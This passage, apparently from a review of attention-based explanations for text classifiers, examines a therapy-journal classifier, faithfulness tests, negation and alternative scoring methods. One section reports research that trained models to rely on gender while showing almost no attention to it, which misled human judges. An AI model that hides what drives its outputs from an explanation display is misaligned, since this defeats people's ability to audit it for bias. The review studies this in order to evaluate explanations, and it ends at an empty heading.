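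On diabetes notes, the adversary's weights diverged from the originals by an average of 0.41, although its outputs differed by only 0.015 and its F1 score was still 0.775. On film-review sentences, the weights diverged by 0.51 and the outputs differed by 0.036. Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search had overstated how easily the weights could change, but a single network can still produce different weights and nearly the same predictions. However, the context-free model usually performed poorly when given the adversary's weights, with an F1 score of 0.592 on film-review sentences. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that ordinary attention captures information about the words that the adversary's weights lack. Anaemia notes were an exception, perhaps because the adversary's weights had stayed closer to the originals there.

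### "An explanation; not the explanation"

Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation". If an entry contains both "worried" and "anxious", a classifier might predict "negative" whichever word it gives most of the weight. If it gives most to "worried", an attention map that highlights that word still correctly shows its weights. For Jain and Wallace, an explanation should identify what was responsible for the output, and a map can't do that if a very different one would have led to the same output.

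Much of this disagreement is about what "explanation" means, and the two papers are closer on the evidence. Jain and Wallace concede that the attention layer might be very unlikely to produce their adversarial weights, and that a prediction may have several valid explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that their own adversary is a reason for caution for anyone looking for the one faithful explanation of a prediction. Neither paper would support telling a therapist that an entry was classified as negative because of its most negative word.

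Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, criticise both sides. A low correlation between attention and gradient scores cannot show which is wrong, and an adversarial model trained for a different goal is no longer the model being explained. Its existence weakens the argument that attention must be unique, but doesn't show what an ordinary network relies on.

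A later result seems more favourable to attention. In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) grouped hidden states by the rank of their attention weight, with the highest-weighted state from each text in one group, the second-highest in the next, and so on. They then estimated each group's mutual information with the output, which is how much the hidden state reduces uncertainty about the prediction. In LSTMs with additive attention, the correlation between attention weight and mutual information averaged 0.92.

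This finding concerns hidden states, not words, and comes from many texts pooled together, so it does not show that the word with the most attention in any one text was the most important. Wen and colleagues also repeated the test on adversaries like those Wiegreffe and Pinter had trained, and the correlation fell by no more than 0.09. Since networks with very different attention maps pass the test, it cannot confirm that a particular map highlights the right words.

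### Low attention on a word the model relies on

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained classifiers to rely on chosen words while giving them almost no attention. One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians by their short biographies, using data selected so that gender was a strong clue. An ordinary LSTM gave 50.3 per cent of its attention to words such as "she" and "Mr", and was right 96.4 per cent of the time. Without these words, accuracy was 93.3 per cent. The manipulated LSTM gave them less than 0.1 per cent of its attention and was as accurate as the ordinary one. The same method could also hide BERT's reliance on gender.

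In a related task, predicting the gender of a biography's subject, Pruthi and colleagues removed even the small weights that remained on pronouns. The LSTM was still more than 99 per cent accurate, because the recurrent network had already carried the information to neighbouring words. A model that did not mix information between words fell to about 50 per cent. On a sentiment task where irrelevant sentences followed the reviews, moving attention away from the reviews lowered the LSTM's accuracy from 76.9 to about 61 per cent, although BERT's hardly changed.

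The recurrent network in an ordinary journal classifier passes information between words in the same way, even though it is not trained to hide which words it uses. Its prediction could therefore depend on a word that does not rank near the top of the attention table. A therapy service could not rule out the influence of a patient's religion or sexuality, for example, by showing that the relevant words received low attention.

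Three graduate students then judged highlighted biographies, 50 for each type of attention, and said whether gender had influenced the prediction. They answered yes in 66 per cent of cases with ordinary attention and in none with manipulated attention. They also rated how well the highlighted words captured what drove the predictions, on a scale from 1 to 4, and gave ordinary attention 3.00 and manipulated attention 2.67. The sample of readers was very small, and nobody established whether gender had changed the prediction for each biography, so 66 per cent is not a rate of correct answers. But all three students treated a missing highlight as evidence that gender had no influence.

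### Sensible maps that miss the influential word

People can also be satisfied with attention that researchers have trained to look right. In *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019) used an LSTM to predict how one person or group in a news sentence feels about another person, group or thing. They trained the attention weights to match the words that annotators had marked as expressing the feeling. Accuracy rose from 62.4 to 68.7 per cent. Crowd-workers found 93.3 per cent of the trained attention maps sensible, compared with 87.9 per cent of the ordinary ones.

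To find the word that most influenced each prediction, the researchers then replaced one word at a time with an "unknown" marker and measured the loss of confidence. Checking the words in order of their trained attention would take about 17 attempts on average to find that word. Zhong and colleagues report that this is no better than chance, and a random search of a 33-word sentence would also take 17 attempts on average.

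Their other measure is less convincing. On average, the words ranked above the influential one held 0.688 of the attention, which they compare with 0.5 for chance. But if a few words hold most of the attention, the words ranked above nearly any other word will hold more than half of it, so a randomly chosen word would also score above 0.5.

The same training worked much better on a second collection, in which sentences describe one thing as helping or harming another. For correct predictions, the number of attempts fell from 8.5 to 2.0, and training with only 100 marked examples reduced it to 2.1. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the marked passages in the news sentences were too long and included words that the model didn't need. Matching attention to human explanations can therefore make it more faithful, but crowd-workers approved of the maps for the news sentences even though the training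 had failed to do so there.

### The flaw in deletion tests

When researchers delete "worried" from "i am so worried", the classifier receives "i am so", a fragment unlike anything in its training data. The output may change partly because the fragment is unfamiliar, rather than because "worried" is missing. Replacing the word with a marker preserves the text's length but has the same problem if the marker was rare in training. Serrano and Smith's method avoids odd texts, but the output layer may still receive unusual averages of hidden states.

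Madsen and colleagues adapted a remedy from image recognition, which is to train a new model after each removal. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Train a classifier and score every word in every text.
2. Replace the top-scoring 10 per cent of words in each text with a mask token.
3. Train a new classifier on the masked texts and measure its performance.
4. Score the remaining words with the new classifier, mask the next 10 per cent and repeat until every word is masked.
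5. Do the same with randomly chosen words, for comparison.

If the scores are faithful, masking the top-scoring words should reduce performance more than masking random ones. Scoring the words again in each round matters because texts are repetitive. In "i am worried and anxious", a classifier might use only "worried", so a faithful method would give "anxious" a low score. After "worried" is masked, a newly trained classifier can use "anxious" and perform just as well. Without rescoring, that unchanged performance would make the original scores look unfaithful even if they were accurate for the first classifier.

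Madsen and colleagues summarise the result in one number:

faithfulness = (area between the random curve and the score's curve) / (area between the random curve and the floor)

The curves show performance as the share of masked words grows. The floor is performance with every word masked. A score no better than random gets 0 per cent, and a score that brings performance to the floor immediately gets 100 per cent. The table gives the results for LSTMs with attention. Integrated gradients average the gradients at points between an empty input and the actual text.

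| Data | Attention | Gradient | Input × gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 15.7 | 7.6 | 28.0 | 37.8 |
| Full film reviews | 29.8 | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 |
| Diabetes notes | 66.5 | 57.4 | 33.7 | 11.4 |
| Anaemia notes | 7.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.9 |

Attention did well on diabetes notes, where Jain and Wallace had also found it harder to manipulate. On film-review sentences, which are the most similar to journal entries in length and subject, it beat the simple gradient but scored less than half as high as integrated gradients. No method was best on every task, and Madsen and colleagues conclude that researchers need to test faithfulness separately for each model and task. The film-review result is therefore a reason to doubt that attention is the best score for journals, but it doesn't settle the question.

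The test can also underestimate how faithful a good score is, because masking can leak the label. If the procedure masks "worried" mainly in negative entries, any entry that still contains the word is probably not negative, and the new classifier can learn this. Such leaks cannot make a score look more faithful than it is. Retraining is a more serious limitation for the journal word table. Because every round trains a new network, the result describes what to expect from this type of network on this task, not how the particular network behind a published list made its predictions.

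### Tests on transformers

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) proposes a way to avoid retraining transformers that learned language by filling in masked words. The method also masks words during the final training for the classification task, so that masked texts become normal input. Researchers can then mask the highest-scoring words step by step, rescoring the remaining words each time, with the same model throughout. At each step, they also check that the masked texts still resemble the training data. The procedure tests the model that people will use and can be applied to a single text.

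Madsen and colleagues tested gradient methods on RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT, but left out its attention weights because there is no standard way to combine the heads and layers into one score per word. Chrysostomou and Aletras avoided this problem by adding a separate attention layer on top of BERT. When they deleted words in order of these weights, they had to remove 59 per cent of the words to change the prediction, slightly more than with the LSTM.

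Research on transformers has largely moved from individual attention weights to whole heads. In a 2026 review, Kadem and Zheng describe a 2019 experiment in which Michel and colleagues set the output of each of BERT's heads to zero in turn. Most heads contributed little, and those with the highest average attention weights were not always the most important. According to the review, researchers have recently also changed selected heads to suppress toxic output, which is more direct evidence that these heads affect what a model does.

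Removing heads has some of the same problems as deleting words. Setting a head's output to zero may give the rest of the network an input unlike any it received in training, so some researchers substitute the head's average output instead. If two heads do the same job, removing only one has little effect, so both look unimportant until researchers remove them together. Even a clear result identifies only a part of the network, not the words that affected the prediction. If removing one head made BERT miss many negative journal entries, researchers would still have to change "worried" in those entries to learn whether the prediction depended on it.

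## Why "not" is hard to read from a word list

Negations take up a large part of the therapy-journal word table. In the column for texts predicted negative, "not" received 389.3 ten-thousandths of all attention in the test set, "didnt" 237.6, "couldnt" 107.2, "wont" 98.5 and "cant" 83.4. Together they received 916.0, or about 9 per cent. Texts predicted negative received about 58 per cent of all attention, so these five words account for about 16 per cent of the attention in those texts. The share for all negations is probably higher, because the column stops after thirteen words and "dont", "no" and "never" may rank just below the cutoff.

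Shickel and colleagues describe the top words as relating to worry, anxiety and "overall negativity". But grammatical negation doesn't always express an unpleasant feeling. For example, "I am not worried" expresses relief.

### Three readings of the same total

The high total for negations could mean that the network reverses the meaning of nearby words, so that "not" makes "interesting" negative and "worried" less negative. It could also mean that the network treats negation as a sign of distress, whatever the next word is. Or negations may be common in these journals and receive a lot of attention without much effect on the predictions. The invented figures below show how all three could produce the same entry in the table.

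| Reading | Occurrences of "not" | Average weight | Summed attention | Effect of "not" on the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 10 | 0.30 | 3 | depends on the next word |
| Sign of distress | 10 | 0.30 | 3 | always towards "negative" |
| Frequency | 100 | 0.03 | 3 | almost none |

Negations are probably too rare for frequency alone to explain their share of attention. If every word in a text had the same weight, a group of words would receive the same share of attention as its average share of the text, so about one word in eleven would have to be one of these five negations, or between three and four in a 39-word entry. *In Search of State and Trait Emotion Markers in Mobile-Sensed Language* (Carlier, Niemeijer and colleagues, 2022) analysed voice recordings in which Dutch-speaking young adults described what they had been doing and how it made them feel. Negations averaged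 1.3 per cent of their words, and 3.3 per cent for the person who used them most. Dutch speech is only a rough guide to English journals, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the network gave negations more than an even share of attention. These counts don't show whether the network used negations to reverse the meaning of the next word, reacted to negation in general, or put weight on hidden states that barely affected the output.

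### Negation scope

According to *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026), understanding a negated sentence requires at least recognising the negation and working out its scope. The scope is the part of the sentence whose meaning the negation reverses or weakens.

| Without "not" | With "not" | Scope of "not" | Change in valence |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am interesting | I am not interesting | interesting | more negative |
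| I am worried | I am not worried | worried | less negative |
| I am very anxious | I am not very anxious | very anxious | somewhat less negative |
| I am worried and busy | I am worried and not busy | busy | little or none |

If a model's score for "negative" were a sum of one fixed number per word, no single number for "not" would fit all four pairs. It would have to be above zero for "interesting", below zero for "worried" and close to zero for "busy". Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make the same point about large language models in *How Language Models Process Negation*. In "The Colosseum is in the country of", the words "Colosseum" and "country" each point towards "Italy" independently. "Not" can apply to any concept, so by itself it gives no information about the answer.

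A summed attention score is also one number per word, so it has the same limitation. Signed contributions only partly remove this limitation, because much of the effect of "not" may pass through the hidden state at "worried".

Negation inside a word is easier to score than a separate "not". "Uncomfortable", which has 254.7 points in the negative column, always combines the same prefix with the same adjective, so one number can describe the result. The researchers also removed punctuation, which made it harder to tell which words some negations apply to. "I could not sleep. Worried about the exam" becomes "i could not sleep worried about the exam", with nothing to mark where the effect of "not" ends.

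### Interaction scores

An interaction score measures the effect that two words have together beyond their separate effects. For "not" and "worried", a researcher needs four versions of a sentence: one with both words, two with only one of them, and one with neither. Deleting "worried" would leave the fragment "i am not", so it is better to replace it with a neutral word such as "tall". If s is the model's score for "negative" before conversion to a probability, the interaction is a difference of differences:

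I = [s(i am not worried) − s(i am worried)] − [s(i am not tall) − s(i am tall)]

Here are invented scores for these four sentences, and for two more with "interesting":

| Last word | Score without "not" | Score with "not" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| tall | 0.1 | 0.5 | +0.4 |
| worried | 2.4 | −0.9 | −3.3 |
| interesting | −1.5 | 1.7 | +3.2 |

The interaction between "not" and "worried" is −3.3 − 0.4 = −3.7. Between "not" and "interesting" it is 3.2 − 0.4 = 2.8. This model mostly reverses the next word, but negation in general also has a small effect on its output, which accounts for the 0.4. Averaging the effects of "not" on "worried" (−3.3) and "interesting" (3.2) would give −0.05, which wrongly suggests that "not" hardly matters.

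Researchers should use s because measuring effects in probabilities can show an interaction that is absent from the scores. Suppose "not" always adds exactly 2 to the score. A score that starts at 0 then rises from a probability of 0.50 to 0.88, whereas a score that starts at 3 rises only from 0.95 to 0.99. The journal classifier has four labels, so s could be log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of "negative". The choice of neutral word also matters, so averaging over several would be safer than using "tall" alone.

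A linear model that adds up single-word counts has an interaction of zero for every pair of words. The journal group's 2016 logistic regression avoided this limitation by treating pairs such as "not anxious" as separate features. Their 2017 version apparently used only single words but was just three percentage points less accurate than the best network. Most journal entries can therefore be labelled correctly without reversing the meaning of negated words, so the network's accuracy is not evidence that it handles negation well.

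### When attention on a negation misleads

*Reducing social biases in text-based emotion prediction* (Plisiecki, 2026) gives an example of a misleading attention display. Its model predicts valence from the grammatical structure of a text and the emotional ratings of its words, without receiving the words themselves. The model scored "I am happy" at 0.68 and "I am not happy" at 0.43. In the attention graph, the large circle for "not" suggests that the model used "not" to reverse "happy".

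However, the path that carried emotional information from "happy" did not pass through "not". Plisiecki therefore tried a sentence in which "not" applied to something else. "I am happy, and tall" scored 0.69, and "I am happy, and not tall" scored 0.431. "Not" lowered the score by 0.25 when it applied to "happy" and by 0.26 when it applied to "tall", a difference of only about 0.01. In these sentences, the model gave a lower score when "not" was present, whichever word it applied to. The attention graph correctly showed that "not" mattered, but it did not show that its scope made almost no difference to the score. This evidence comes from one unusual model and four sentences, none of which contains a negative word such as "worried".

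Fixed rules for scope may not help much either. Plisiecki also tested VADER, a program that uses rules to adjust the ratings of emotional words, for example when a negation is nearby. Its valence predictions correlated with human ratings at 0.46, compared with 0.45 for a plain word list. The two use different word ratings, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the rules.

Mistakes about scope also occur in clinical text. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *A Variational Approach to Unsupervised Sentiment Analysis*, trained classifiers to find hip fractures in radiology reports. The version that ignored word order was right 91 per cent of the time, but many of the fractures it missed were in reports that contained both "no" and "fracture", such as one that said "no lesion, there is fracture". Among the words this model weighted most heavily for "no fracture", "no" came second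 and "fracture" third, presumably because the phrase "no fracture" is so common. The list does not show that the two words belong together.

A version that used short runs of neighbouring words was right 94 per cent of the time. It still missed a displaced fracture in a report that later included the words "no other fracture or dislocation identified". Zeng and colleagues suspect that the model treated this as "no fracture". A journal entry such as "no panic today but still worried about tomorrow" could cause a similar mistake.

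Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt (2024), in *How and where does CLIP process negation?*, tested whether attention on a negation shows that a model has handled it correctly. CLIP, a program that matches images with text, had to choose between captions for a picture, such as "There are giraffes" and "There are no giraffes", and was right in 69 per cent of cases. A few attention heads, mostly in the early layers, focused on "no", but they did so about equally whether CLIP chose correctly or not. The correlation between attention and performance did not reach 0.2 in any of these heads. Replacing CLIP's internal vectors one at a time also showed that the vectors at the position of "no" mattered mainly in the first few layers. After that, the information had moved to the end of the sentence.

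### Minimal pairs and large language models

The giraffe captions are a minimal pair, two texts that differ in only one element. Any difference in the output must come from that element, so minimal pairs test negation much more directly than attention weights do. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) uses 350 pairs in each of four languages to isolate the effect of negation inside a language model. No predicate appears in both the development and the test pairs, and a further test uses more natural sentences. These precautions matter because models can learn the format of a test. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026) reports that training on examples from two negation benchmarks leads to almost perfect scores on them.

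Zhou and colleagues tested six open language models on 648 pairs of prompts, such as "An animal that can fly is a" and "An animal that cannot fly is a". The models scored the correct answer above the incorrect one for 92 to 97 per cent of the plain prompts but only 45 to 58 per cent of the negated ones, where answers like "bird" often still scored higher. Yet in 95 to 98 per cent of pairs, the negation moved the scores towards the correct answer. Turning off attention in the later layers raised accuracy on negated prompts to between 64 and 69 per cent, so these layers had been promoting answers usually associated with the negated word.

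A valence classifier could fail in the same way. It might give "i am not worried" a lower score than "i am worried" and still label both sentences negative. Researchers should therefore report changes in the score as well as in the label.

Newer models also have trouble with negated questions. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, built a benchmark of 105,048 examples from questions about facts, logic and images. When a model had answered the plain question correctly, they asked the negated version, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer 52 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 40 per cent of the time. Across all eight models, the rate ranged from 37 to 71 per cent. The six open models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it. These figures are not error rates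 for valence classifiers, since judging the feeling in "I am not worried" may be much easier than answering such an odd question. The test also left out OpenAI's and Anthropic's most capable models.

Both studies examined the models' internal states, and their findings make two of the readings of "not" plausible. Yoon and colleagues found that negation shifts a model's internal state in a similar direction whatever the question is about. A classifier built on such a model could learn to treat that shift as a sign of distress. Zhou and colleagues found that models also form a combined meaning, such as "solid" for "not gas". A classifier could use that meaning to reverse the valence of a phrase.

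### Negation words in anxious and depressed writing

If distressed people use more negations, a classifier that treats negations as a sign of distress would be partly right. Psychologists have tested that premise by counting negations, usually with software called Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, and the results are mixed.

Carlier and colleagues asked participants to rate their emotions ten times a day for two weeks and to record a voice message after each survey. In 1,015 recordings from 51 people, participants used negations more often when they felt worse than usual, and specifically when they felt sadder, angrier or more stressed. Negations were not significantly related to anxiety. The significant correlations between word categories and momentary emotions ranged from 0.11 to 0.25 in size, so a category explained at most about 6 per cent of the variation in an emotion. Negations in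 what participants typed on their phones were not significantly related to their emotions. People who generally felt worse did not use significantly more negations than other people.

Evidence linking negations to anxiety is mixed. *Toward Linguistic Recognition of Generalized Anxiety Disorder* reports a significant positive correlation between generalised anxiety and negations in expressive writing. In *A randomised cross over trial examining the linguistic markers of depression*, however, O'Dea, Batterham and colleagues (2025) gave 218 adults with at least moderate symptoms eight kinds of writing task, including text messages, emotion diaries and essays, and compared 113 word categories with scores for depression and anxiety. Negations were not among the significant categories in any task or in all the texts combined.

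This null result does not rule out a weak relation. With so many categories to test, O'Dea and colleagues had to set a strict threshold, and the smallest significant correlation in the combined texts was 0.21. A correlation of 0.15 would probably have gone undetected. Correlations were also harder to find because all the participants had symptoms, which reduced the differences between them.

*Detecting Signs of Depression in Tweets in Spanish* reports larger differences. Negation words occurred in 21.7 per cent of tweets from a control group and 34.2 per cent of tweets from users classed as depressive. In a set of 1,000 tweets classed as depressive, the figure was 45.5 per cent. Tweets averaged 0.28 negations for the controls and 0.49 for the depressive users, a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. Even so, a single negation is weak evidence that a tweet came from a depressive user.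 If one tweet in ten did, finding a negation would raise the probability from 10 to about 15 per cent.

In the journal table, the average text predicted negative had six to seven times as much attention on "not" as other texts. As a rough comparison, depressive users wrote less than twice as many negations per tweet as the controls. If negation counts in the journals differ by a similar amount, most of the gap in attention must come from larger weights on each "not".

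Reviews can make this evidence look more settled than it is. *Linguistic markers of emotional reactivity* (Ta-Johnson, Swafford and colleagues, 2026) lists negations among the words linked to anxiety, but its own study of 106 emergency call takers and dispatchers did not test them. Counting negations also ignores what they negate, so "I am not worried" and "I am not happy" both add one to the total. A weak correlation between negation counts and distress could therefore hide opposite patterns.

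### A test to decide between the readings

Shickel and colleagues' network could be tested with minimal pairs that put "not" before positive, negative and neutral words, and pairs that put it outside the scope of the emotional word. The three readings predict different changes in the score for "negative":

| Change to the text | Reversal | Sign of distress | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| "calm" to "not calm" | rises | rises | almost none |
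| "worried" to "not worried" | falls | rises | almost none |
| "tall" to "not tall" | almost none | rises | almost none |
| "worried and tall" to "worried and not tall" | almost none | rises | almost none |

Reversal and a general reaction to negation both raise the score in pairs with positive words. In pairs with "worried", reversal lowers the score while a general reaction still raises it, so these pairs can distinguish the two. If the network does both, the neutral pairs measure the general reaction and the interaction scores measure the reversal.

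A few hundred pairs of each type, built from many different emotional words, would keep one unusual word from skewing the result. Adding "not" also makes a text longer, which can change the attention weights. Quantmeyer and colleagues dealt with this by adding "some" to captions without a negation. Here, "also" could serve the same purpose, as in "i am also worried" and "i am not worried". Annotators should label the pairs too, since they may read some denials of worry as signs of worry.

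Each negation needs its own set of pairs. "Couldnt" had 98 per cent of its attention in texts predicted negative, compared with 90 per cent for "not", perhaps because "couldnt" often describes something a patient failed to do. The network might treat "couldnt" as a sign of distress but use "not" to reverse the meaning of the next word. It would then probably misclassify "i couldnt be happier" as negative.

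The researchers should then add and remove negations in real journal entries, because a network may handle a patient's writing differently from short invented sentences. Anyone with access to the trained network could test it on the invented pairs without seeing the private journals.

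## Other ways to score words, and how far they agree

Minimal pairs show how a classifier treats one chosen word, such as "not", but scoring every word in an ordinary journal entry requires a more general method. Integrated gradients, Shapley values and relevance propagation can all give positive and negative scores, and they trace influence back to the input words rather than only to the hidden states. Each method also depends on a choice that the classifier doesn't determine, such as how to represent the text without a given word.

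### Integrated gradients

A simple gradient score can miss an important word when the classifier is already confident. If "worried" has pushed the probability of "negative" to 0.998, a small change to the word's vector barely changes that probability, so the word gets a low score despite its strong effect.

Integrated gradients avoids this by starting from a blank reference text, such as a row of padding tokens, and moving gradually to the real text. If x contains the word vectors of the real text, x′ those of the reference, and F is the output, the score of word t is

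IGₜ = (xₜ − x′ₜ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + a(x − x′))/∂xₜ da

As a goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the reference to the real text. The integral averages the gradient along the way, and the formula multiplies this average by the distance that the word's vector has moved. The scores sum to the total change in the output:

Σₜ IGₜ = F(x) − F(x′)

Suppose only "worried" matters, and it raises the score for "negative" evenly from 0 at the reference to 6 at the real text. The probability of "negative" then rises from 0.500 to 0.998. Multiplying the gradient at the real text by the input gives "worried" only 0.015, whereas integrated gradients gives it the whole rise of 0.498.

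Unlike an attention weight, an integrated gradients score has a sign and includes a word's full effect through the recurrent network, its neighbours' hidden states and the attention weights. It takes more computation, because a program approximates the integral by computing the gradient at many points, often several dozen, between a baseline input and the actual text. Most of these points correspond to no real text, so the network may produce odd outputs there, much as it may when researchers delete words.

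The scores also depend on the reference text. Most of the therapy journals were negative, so a classifier might give a blank reference text a 0.60 probability of "negative". The scores would then explain only the difference from 0.60, so they would sum to zero for an entry that also received 0.60, even though the classifier predicted "negative".

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are words and the winnings are the model's output. The method adds the words in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the output when it joins:

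φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

N is the number of words, S is any set of words that excludes word i, and v(S) is the output when only the words in S are present.

The invented scores for "i am not worried" from the discussion of negation can serve as an example. When "worried" is absent, "tall" takes its place.

| Words present | Text | Score for "negative" |
|---|---|---|
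| neither | i am tall | 0.1 |
| "not" | i am not tall | 0.5 |
| "worried" | i am worried | 2.4 |
| both | i am not worried | −0.9 |

Adding "not" first raises the score by 0.4, while adding it after "worried" lowers the score by 3.3. Its Shapley value is the average of these changes, −1.45. Adding "worried" first raises the score by 2.3, while adding it after "not" lowers the score by 1.4, so its Shapley value is 0.45. The two values sum to −1.0, the change in score from 0.1 with neither word to −0.9 with both.

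Leave-one-out scores for the same sentence are −3.3 for "not" and −1.4 for "worried", so the leave-one-out score and Shapley value for "worried" differ even in sign. Both are correct, because leave-one-out measures the effect of "worried" when "not" is present, while the Shapley value also counts its effect without "not".

The substitute word also matters. With "interesting" as the substitute instead of "tall", the earlier figures give −0.05 for "not" and 0.65 for "worried". The score of "not" shrinks almost to zero, although the model and the sentence are the same.

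Exact Shapley values quickly become impractical to compute as texts get longer, because a 39-word entry already has about 550 billion combinations of words. SHAP, the usual software framework for these scores, therefore estimates them from a sample of these combinations. In *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) computed exact values only for texts of at most 15 tokens. For longer texts, they estimated one of their own Shapley-style scores from 100 sampled combinations per text.

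### Relevance propagation

Relevance propagation starts with the output and divides it among the parts of the network that produced it, layer by layer, until it reaches the words. In its basic form, each unit passes its relevance down in proportion to what it received:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is what unit i contributed to unit j in the layer above. If a unit with a relevance of 2 received 3 from one input and −1 from another, it passes down 3 and −1, which still sum to 2. But if it received 3 and −2.9, it passes down 60 and −58. Practical versions prevent such extremes by adding a small constant to the denominator or by ignoring negative contributions, and these rules can produce different word scores.

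Transformers need a further rule because attention multiplies a weight by a value vector, and both depend on the words. If the rule gives all the relevance to the value, it ignores the words that influenced the weight. Chefer and colleagues' Generic Attention Explainability, a method from 2021, instead multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, drops negative results, averages the heads and accumulates the result through the layers:

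Ā = mean over heads of max(0, A ⊙ ∂F/∂A)

R ← R + ĀR

R starts as the identity matrix. The procedure resembles attention rollout, but the gradient makes the scores specific to one class. Dropping the negative results removes the evidence against that class.

Relevance propagation takes little compute, only about one forward and one backward pass. Its main drawback is the work of writing a suitable rule for every kind of layer. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) compared two versions by how well they matched words that people had marked in film-review sentences. The version that continued down to the input words had an F1 score of 0.339, while one that stopped at the final transformer block had 0.218.

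### Anxiety in 2,000 short speeches

Teferra and Rose (2023), in *Predicting Generalized Anxiety Disorder From Impromptu Speech Transcripts*, used integrated gradients on speech transcripts. They recruited 2,000 English speakers online and asked them to imagine an interview for their dream job and tell a camera for five minutes why they should get it. The task was designed to cause moderate stress. Participants also completed the GAD-7, a questionnaire about anxiety symptoms over the previous two weeks.

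Of the 2,000 people, 620 scored 10 or more out of 21, the usual screening threshold. The researchers randomly selected 620 of the others to balance the groups. They then fine-tuned Longformer, a transformer that can process long texts, to predict from a transcript which group a person was in. For comparison, they trained a logistic regression on counts of words in different categories.

The transformer's area under the ROC curve was 0.64, compared with 0.58 for the word counts. So if one person is picked at random from the anxious group and one from the other, the transformer gives the anxious person the higher score 64 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. The test set had only about 248 people, so each figure has a margin of error of roughly 0.07 and the advantage over word counts is uncertain.

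Teferra and Rose then computed integrated gradients for every token in every transcript and counted the scores with an absolute value above 0.05. They name the software they used but not the reference text.

| Token | Number of high scores | Share towards "anxious" |
|---|---|---|
| "I" | 3,459 | 88% |
| filled pause, such as "um" | 3,434 | 59% |
| "and" | 1,595 | 57% |
| silent pause | 14,490 | 20% |

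The researchers read the surrounding text to find out why a token's direction varied. "I" often pointed towards "anxious" before a filled pause or at the start of a sentence in the middle of a speech. It pointed the other way in "I am imaginative" and "I was able to remember all their names". Silent pauses usually counted against anxiety but counted towards it near an "um" or soon after a sentence began. The researchers acknowledge that these patterns are their subjective reading. They did not change the phrases and rerun the model to test whether the context was responsible.

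None of these tokens is among the top words in the therapy-journal table, where "worried", "not" and "anxious" rank highest. But the speech table includes only tokens that often had high scores in both directions. If "worried" always moved the prediction towards "anxious", it would not be in the table. People trying to impress an employer also have little reason to say that they are worried, whereas TAO Connect asks patients to log their worries. The two models also had different targets, since the journal classifier predicted how annotators would label a text and the speech model predicted a questionnaire result.

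Like summed attention, these counts depend on frequency, and silent pauses are very common in speech. The speech table is more informative than the journal table because its signs show that the same token can push the prediction either way. Among all 2,000 speakers, the words at the top of the journal list correlated only weakly with the GAD-7 anxiety score (0.07 for negations and 0.06 for anxiety words).

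### Attention and human-marked evidence in medical coding

Medical coding is a better test of word scores on clinical text because professionals have marked the evidence. Hospitals assign standard codes to each patient's diagnoses and procedures, and a human coder checking a program's suggested code needs to find the relevant passage in a long record. *MDACE* (2023) is a public collection of hospital records in which professional coders marked the words that justify each code.

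Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024), in *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, point out that most earlier studies of explainable coding used attention weights without comparing them with other scores. They compared attention with gradient methods, LIME, SHAP and word removal. Attention and gradient scores often disagreed about the most important tokens, but their errors rarely overlapped, so the researchers multiplied the two:

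AttInGradₜ = αₜ × ‖xₜ ⊙ ∂f/∂xₜ‖

The second factor is the length of the vector obtained by multiplying the token's input vector, entry by entry, by its gradient. A token needs a high value on both factors to rank highly. For example, a full stop with an attention weight of 0.60 and a gradient factor of 0.1 scores 0.06, while "hypertension" with 0.30 and 0.5 scores 0.15. Edin and colleagues report that this product was substantially more faithful and more plausible than earlier methods. But because both factors are always positive, the product can't show whether a word counted for or against a code.

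They also trained classifiers to rely less on irrelevant words, for instance by penalising large gradients. With the product score, these classifiers' explanations were about as good as, or better than, those of a classifier whose attention had been trained to match human-marked evidence. This helps a team building a new classifier, but it can't improve the explanations of an existing one.

Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Evidence*, examined two of these classifiers on 61 hospital discharge summaries. The better one, trained on human-marked evidence, highlighted at least one correct token in roughly 80 per cent of cases, but exact matches were much rarer. About half of the complete misses were harmless, because the classifier had highlighted words with the same meaning elsewhere in the record.

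The human marks are an imperfect standard too. Edin and colleagues note that coders may mark only the first mention of a condition, so a program that highlights the second mention looks wrong. For *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2026) therefore had medical professionals annotate 150 newer records more thoroughly, with about 36 marked passages per record, compared with 14 in *MDACE*.

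Valence would probably be harder to mark than most diagnoses. Beckh and colleagues found only eight different wordings, such as "hypertension" and "HTN", in 133 passages marked for high blood pressure. The 20 passages marked for a history of smoking had 19 different wordings, including "the distant past", which makes sense only in context. Patients can express unpleasant feelings in at least as many ways. Even a close match between a program's highlights and human marks shows only that the highlights are plausible.

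### How often methods disagree

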